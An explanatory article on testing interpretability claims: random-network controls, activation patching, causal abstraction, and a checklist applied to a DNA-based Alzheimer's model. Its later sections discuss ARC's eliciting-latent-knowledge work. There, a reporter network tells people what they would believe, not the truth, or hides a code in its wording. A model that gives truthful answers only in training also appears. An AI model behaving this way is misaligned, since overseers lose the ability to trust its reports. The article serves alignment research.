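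Here $\mu$ describes how often each question $q$ comes up, and $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. For the bank's lending rule, suppose $D$ is 1 when the rule and the network disagree and 0 when they agree. They disagree on 6% of ordinary applications, so the error is 0.06. If half the questions use applications with the postcode changed, and the two disagree on 40% of those, the error is 0.23. An analyst who chooses the questions after seeing the answers can make the same rule look good or bad, so the analyst has to choose them beforehand, or at least report the choice.

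### The dead salmon

The paper takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to track the emotional content of the pictures. The neuroscientists had deliberately not corrected for the number of places tested, so some places passed the test by chance.

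The 2025 paper repeats the demonstration with BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers replaced the trained parameters with random numbers, gave the network 300 sentences from film reviews, and looked for patterns in its activations that distinguished positive reviews from negative ones. Although this randomized network had never learned anything, several patterns correlated with sentiment at the 5% significance level, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than guessing.

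Correcting for the number of tests gets rid of the correlations, as it did for the salmon. The probe is a harder problem because a random network scrambles its input without destroying it. "Wonderful" and "dreadful" produce different activations in almost any network, and a probe trained on labelled reviews can learn which is which. A probe's success on a trained network therefore has to be compared with its success on random ones. The paper's test gives a p-value, the usual measure of how easily chance could produce a result:

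$$p = \frac{1 + \text{random networks that score at least as well}}{1 + \text{random networks tried}}$$

If 7 of 100 random networks match the trained one, $p$ is 8/101, or about 0.08. Twenty random networks are enough to get $p$ below 0.05 if none of them does as well as the trained network.

The researchers applied this test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random networks for each. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none was significantly better than probes on random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers were significantly better. The other layers may still contain the information, but much of it is already present in the words themselves, so finding it in a layer is no evidence that the model computed it.

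Earlier researchers had found that probes could read the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations, which suggested that the model had learned a map. For its last test, the 2025 paper repeated this with a small model, Pythia-160M, and randomised its layers but kept the trained list of numbers that stands for each word. Probes on those lists alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing the lists through random layers lowered this to about 0.38. The trained layers improved on the random ones by a modest but statistically clear amount. So the model's layers do build up some geographic information, but a good part of it is already in the lists.

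Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that the usual automatic scores for features don't distinguish a trained network from a random one. The developers of the protein model RumiFold included a control, but it was an untrained autoencoder, so the comparison shows only that training the autoencoder helped. To show that the features came from what the protein model had learned, they would need to train a second autoencoder on a protein model with random parameters.

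Researchers can also use narrower controls, such as randomising a single layer to see whether it matters, or using a half-trained copy of the model to see when a feature appeared. Many of these controls need no retraining and very little computing time, so the effort involved is rarely a good reason to omit them. Passing them is only weak evidence that an explanation is correct, because it can easily outperform one extracted from a random network and still be wrong about the trained network.

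### Information that the model ignores

Probes can pick up information that later layers ignore. Hu and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which language models encoded sentence properties that their training task did not require. Anyone who took a successful probe as evidence that the models used those properties would have misdescribed how the models worked.

In brains, too, researchers can use scans of large parts of the visual system to tell what kind of object a person is looking at, but activity in only some of those regions predicts how the person will categorise it. Hu and colleagues therefore separate the information a system represents from the information its later stages use. Researchers have to intervene on the system to show that it uses the information.

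### Swapping activations between two runs

Deleting an activation can put a network into a state that no real input would produce. Activation patching partly avoids this by replacing the activation with its value from another run of the network.

Suppose the dog network is given a photograph of a husky on snow and then one of the same husky on bare ground. As before, each unit of wolf-like face adds 0.5 to the husky score and each unit of snow adds 1.2, so the photograph with snow scores $6 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 1.2 = 5.4$ and the one without scores 3. Researchers run the network on the second photograph again, but set the activation of the third neuron, which carries snow, to its value of 2 from the first photograph. If the score rises to 5.4, that neuron accounts for the whole difference between the two scores. If the score stays at 3, later layers don't use that neuron's activation. The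 results can depend on which second photograph the researchers choose and how they measure the effect, so a careful study tries several of each.

Patching shows that a part of the network matters, but a good explanation also includes a claim about what that part does. Causal abstraction tests this claim. Researchers must first write the explanation as a small program, then match each variable in it to a part of the network. If the explanation is correct, changing that part should affect the network's output in the same way that changing the variable affects the program's output.

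For example, suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone claims that it first adds the first two and stores the subtotal in a particular group of activations. Researchers run the network on 4, 5 and 6 and save the group's values, which should represent 9. They then run it on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the group's values with the saved ones during the run. If the claim is right, the output should be $9 + 3 = 12$. If the group held only a copy of the first number, the output would be $4 + 2 + 3 = 9$. Researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and report how often the output matches the claim's prediction, which is called interchange-intervention accuracy.

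This is one of the strictest tests available, but researchers can unintentionally let a false explanation pass. They have to find the group of activations that holds the subtotal. If the search allows any mathematical function of the activations, however complicated, the function can do the addition itself, just as an oversized probe can learn to detect snow. *The Dead Salmons* cites a 2025 proof by Denis Sutter and colleagues that methods of this kind can, in general, find explanations for random networks. High accuracy is evidence for an explanation only if the function is simple and the same procedure fails on a random network.

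### Networks that make up for a missing part

An intervention can also make an important part look useless. The paper's smallest example is a network whose input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal units, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Removing just one unit doesn't change the output, because the other still copies the input. A researcher who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

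Researchers often work the other way round, by looking for a small set of parts that can reproduce the behaviour alone. That also goes wrong here:

| Explanation | Right on ordinary inputs? | Predicted output when $X=0$ and $A$ is set to 1 | Predicted output when $X=0$ and $B$ is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only $A$ matters | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Only $B$ matters | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Either is enough | Yes | 1 | 1 |
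| The real network | | 1 | 1 |

All three explanations fit ordinary inputs perfectly. Preferring the simplest one doesn't help, because "only $A$" and "only $B$" are equally simple. Only the interventions in the last two columns show that either unit is enough. We know which interventions to try in this example, but finding the right ones in a large network with backup routes that operate only on some inputs is an open problem.

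So if deleting the network's feature for postcodes did not change the bank's decisions, that would not show that the network ignores postcodes. It might still get the same information from something else, such as the names of employers.

When researchers remove an attention head (a unit that moves information between words) from a language model, later parts of the model often make up for some of the loss, by amounts that vary with the input. Hu and colleagues compare this to an experiment on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupted the birds' singing immediately, but birds in which the region had been permanently destroyed recovered their song. The sudden change had also disturbed other regions. The effect of an intervention therefore depends on both the part that is changed and how the rest of the system reacts.

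An experiment on mice shows how to study a system whose parts can back each other up. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, activity in both halves of a brain region predicts what it will do. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait before the movement. Each half could apparently hold the plan and restore it in the other. This suggests testing artificial neural networks by removing suspected backups together as well as one at a time.

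Even when removing a part has a clear effect, the part's function can remain uncertain. If the husky score collapses without the third neuron, the neuron might represent snow, or it might supply a constant value that later layers need for every photograph. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state the proposed function first and work out what should and should not change if they are right. For example, if the neuron represents snow, removing it should have little effect on the score for a husky on bare ground.

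### New cases and new training runs

An explanation that fits the training cases should also predict what the model will do on unfamiliar ones, including its mistakes. Anyone who had worked out that the K2-Horizon models acted as if every project were in /workspace could have predicted trouble with other folders. Extracted explanations often fail this test. *The Dead Salmons* reports that explanations that pick out a small circuit in a network frequently don't carry over to new inputs. The orbit transformer shows why this matters, since describing an orbit as an ellipse and calculating it from a force give the same path until a rocket fires its engine.

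If another training run or another method gives a different explanation, at least one of the explanations may be an accident of the procedure. Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders for the same layer shared only 30% of their individual features. But Hu and colleagues argue that researchers should respond to a failure at one level by looking at another. They cite a 2026 result that the features in separately trained autoencoders can differ while the larger groups of directions those features cover stay much the same. Other studies found that language models of different sizes, or at different stages of training, used similar algorithms but carried them out with different parts. A second run may therefore confirm that a group of directions carries information about weather, even if it doesn't confirm that feature 1,204 means snow.

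When several explanations pass every available test, researchers should report all of them. In the two-unit network, a researcher who can test only ordinary inputs should report that $A$, $B$ or both could be responsible.

A trustworthy explanation also lists what it leaves out. Readers tend to assume that factors it doesn't mention don't matter, so a loan rule that omits postcodes may lead them to think the network ignores postcodes. The analyst could write that the rule disagrees with the network on 6% of applications, mostly from the self-employed, and that no one has tested it on applicants under 21. A compact proof requires this kind of disclosure because it counts everything the explanation leaves out as a possible error.

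### Evidence from outside the model

An explanation could pass all these tests and still be wrong about the world, because the tests all concern the model. Hu and colleagues say that a mechanism found in a model is at first only a source of hypotheses. They want those hypotheses tested independently of the interpretability work and, where possible, of the model itself. A second model trained on similar data isn't independent enough, as the links shared by Geneformer and scGPT showed.

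If the outside evidence is strong enough, as with the theorem about knots, people can skip most of the other requirements. *The Dead Salmons* also exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them. The tests on the model matter most when people want to rely on the model itself, or when checking the world directly is too expensive, slow or dangerous.

### When people choose the explanation that convinces them

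In the experiments so far, no one trained the network to make its explanation look good. If developers train a model to explain what it knows and reward it when people find the explanation convincing, the training favours convincing explanations whether or not they are true. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has studied a simplified version of this problem since 2021.

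*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment in which an AI system controls the machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. A network called the predictor forecasts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences look good only because a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor presumably has to represent the theft somewhere in its activations.

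The developers therefore train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. The "direct translator" puts what the predictor represents into words. The "human simulator" answers with what it works out a person watching the video would believe.

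| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief hides the theft behind a picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training cases are all like the first two rows, where the reporters agree, so both have the same loss. People can't label the third row correctly because they don't know the diamond is gone. Labeling mistakes give the human simulator a lower loss than the honest reporter. If people mislabel 20 of 10,000 training cases, the human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, including the wrong ones, while the honest reporter matches 9,980.

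The same could happen with a model of disease that generates explanations for doctors. An explanation of what the model has learned will match what doctors expect to hear where medicine is right. When medicine is wrong, doctors would probably prefer an explanation that repeats their mistake, even though extraction could teach them the most in those cases.

### Can training favour the honest reporter?

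ARC looks for answers by playing a game. One side proposes a training method, and the other describes a situation in which it would produce the wrong reporter. A method fails as soon as anyone finds one plausible situation, however unlikely. Christiano and colleagues worked through several proposals this way in 2021. Early the next year ARC invited more from the public, and according to Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 and paid out $274,000. These are some of the main ideas from both rounds:

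| Proposal | Why it might favour honesty | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| People stage thefts that would fool other people, then label them | The labels come from someone who knows what happened | A reporter that reasons like a very well-informed person gets these right but misses tricks no person understands |
| AI assistants teach people more before they label | People can judge harder cases | Learning to predict may be far cheaper than making the knowledge understandable |
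| People adopt the best predictive model a search can find (imitative generalisation) | People know as much as the predictor | That model may contain nothing they recognise as a diamond |
| Penalise complicated reporters | Translating doesn't require a model of a whole person | For a large enough predictor, translation is more complicated than imitating a person |
| Penalise sudden changes in the answers | A slightly faster theft is still a theft, but a person's belief flips once it is too fast to see | The predictor may store facts in a form where a tiny change reverses the meaning, like adding "not" to a sentence |
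| Reward answers that help another AI guess the predictor's activations | Honest answers carry information about what happened | The reporter can hide a code in its wording, or in answers that no one can check |

Another proposal is to penalise reporters that read activations from late in the predictor's calculation. A human simulator seems to need the finished video, whereas a translator could answer as soon as the predictor had computed that the diamond was gone. But suppose a skilled thief tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal anything. People are then certain to believe the diamond is safe, although its fate is still undecided. A reporter that answers as early as possible would report that the diamond is safe, which would be wrong if the thief then stole it.

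It is hard to tell the reporters apart by intervening on the predictor. Researchers could change the part that represents the diamond, leave the predicted video alone, and see whether the reporter's answer changes. But they would need to know which part that is, and they were training a reporter to find that out. They could instead reward any reporter whose answers vary among situations that look identical on camera, but a dishonest reporter could get this reward by using irrelevant activations to choose at random among the stories that fit the video.

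These failures aren't inevitable. ARC looks for a method that works even in the worst case, because it worries that one that only works in practice might fail as models become more capable than people. Someone extracting a warning sign from medical records could reasonably accept a method that ARC rejects. A practical check, similar to the test of activation oracles, would be to plant facts in a model, choosing ones that contradict what the judges believe, and see whether its explanations give those facts or the judges' beliefs. A method that passed might still fail on facts no person could understand.

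### Where the problem stands

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that within a year they would either make significant progress or learn clearly why the problem was hard. Five years later, the problem still has no accepted solution. A 2026 Anthropic post on automating alignment research lists eliciting latent knowledge among the tasks that are hard to supervise, unlike problems such as deception that have public benchmarks.

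Some researchers have tried to find truth in a model's activations without human labels, so that there is no human judgement to imitate. The best-known method, contrast-consistent search, records the activations for each question twice, once with "yes" added and once with "no". It then looks for a direction along which the two sets of activations get clearly opposite scores, because one answer should be true and the other false.

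Features other than truth could also separate the two. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this method and several others on Llama models, using questions with known answers to grade the results. On a collection of political statements, most methods picked out a statement's political leaning instead of its truth, even though the prompt asked about truth. Many also did badly when nearly all the training examples were of one kind, as they would be in a search for rare computer attacks. On political questions with no factual answer, the methods were often as confident as on arithmetic, and one marked every liberal answer as correct.

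Training on easy questions with known answers and hoping the result carries over to hard ones was also unreliable, as was combining the two approaches. Canavan and colleagues warn that these failures could go unnoticed, because people would use such methods mainly where they have no correct answers to check against.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes labelling each training example with the quality of the oversight behind it. After training the model on examples with a range of oversight quality, developers would ask it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were checking. The hope is that the model learns how answers change as evaluators improve, and extends that trend beyond the evaluators it was trained on. But no training example comes from an ideal evaluator, so the model could instead become a better-informed human simulator, answering as if for a very good human evaluator.

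The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has turned to the more basic question of how to explain a network's behaviour at all. On its blog, one of its researchers described 2025 as the fastest period of conceptual and theoretical progress since 2022. In his 2026 post *Returning to ARC*, Christiano announced that he was back as executive director and set out the plan. Researchers would find an explanation of why a model does well on its training data, use it to predict how the model will behave on new kinds of input, and use those predictions to improve the training. For example, researchers might learn from the explanation that a model gives truthful answers only when it classifies its situation as training.

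The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, as mathematicians and physicists tend to assume. Christiano thinks this is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was, so that a computer could search for both in a similar way. He gives this less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10%, and thinks there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months if the approach is going to fail.

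An explanation found by such a search might be too long for anyone to read. Software could still use it to warn that a model was about to behave differently, but people would have to trust the warning without understanding the reasons for it.

### Checking the fragment-length rule

Goodfire's work on Pleiades led to the claims that the model relies on the length of DNA fragments to detect Alzheimer's disease and that eleven length measurements can help identify patients. The table applies the requirements to both claims.

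| Requirement | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The claim could turn out false | Met | The eleven measurements give every person a score, which could have failed on new people |
| A random network doesn't give the same result | Untested | The study reports no such control. Longer fragments give the model more tokens to read, so even an untrained network's activations might reveal length |
| The model uses the information | Partly met | Attribution linked the predictions to nine features that track length, but attribution is only an estimate |
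| Interventions have the predicted effect | Untested | The study reports no result from removing those features or changing fragment lengths |
| The explanation predicts the model's behaviour on new kinds of cases | Untested | The simple classifier was tried on a second group of people, but its scores there were not compared with those of Pleiades |
| Other runs and methods agree | Untested | The choice of measurements was repeated on 100 resamples, but the study describes only one autoencoder |
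| The explanation states what it leaves out | Unmet | The study warns about its small sample and possible confounders, but not about where the classifier and Pleiades disagree |
| Evidence about the world is independent of the model | Partly met | Diagnoses of 25 new people support the rule, but the interval is wide and sample handling could explain the result |
| People didn't choose the explanation because it was convincing | Met | The researchers expected methylation to matter most |

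Four of the nine rows are untested, and all four are about Pleiades rather than patients. A clinic that wants only a blood test could ignore them and wait for results from more people. A company that wants to offer Pleiades itself to patients would need those four results, which it could get without collecting more blood samples.
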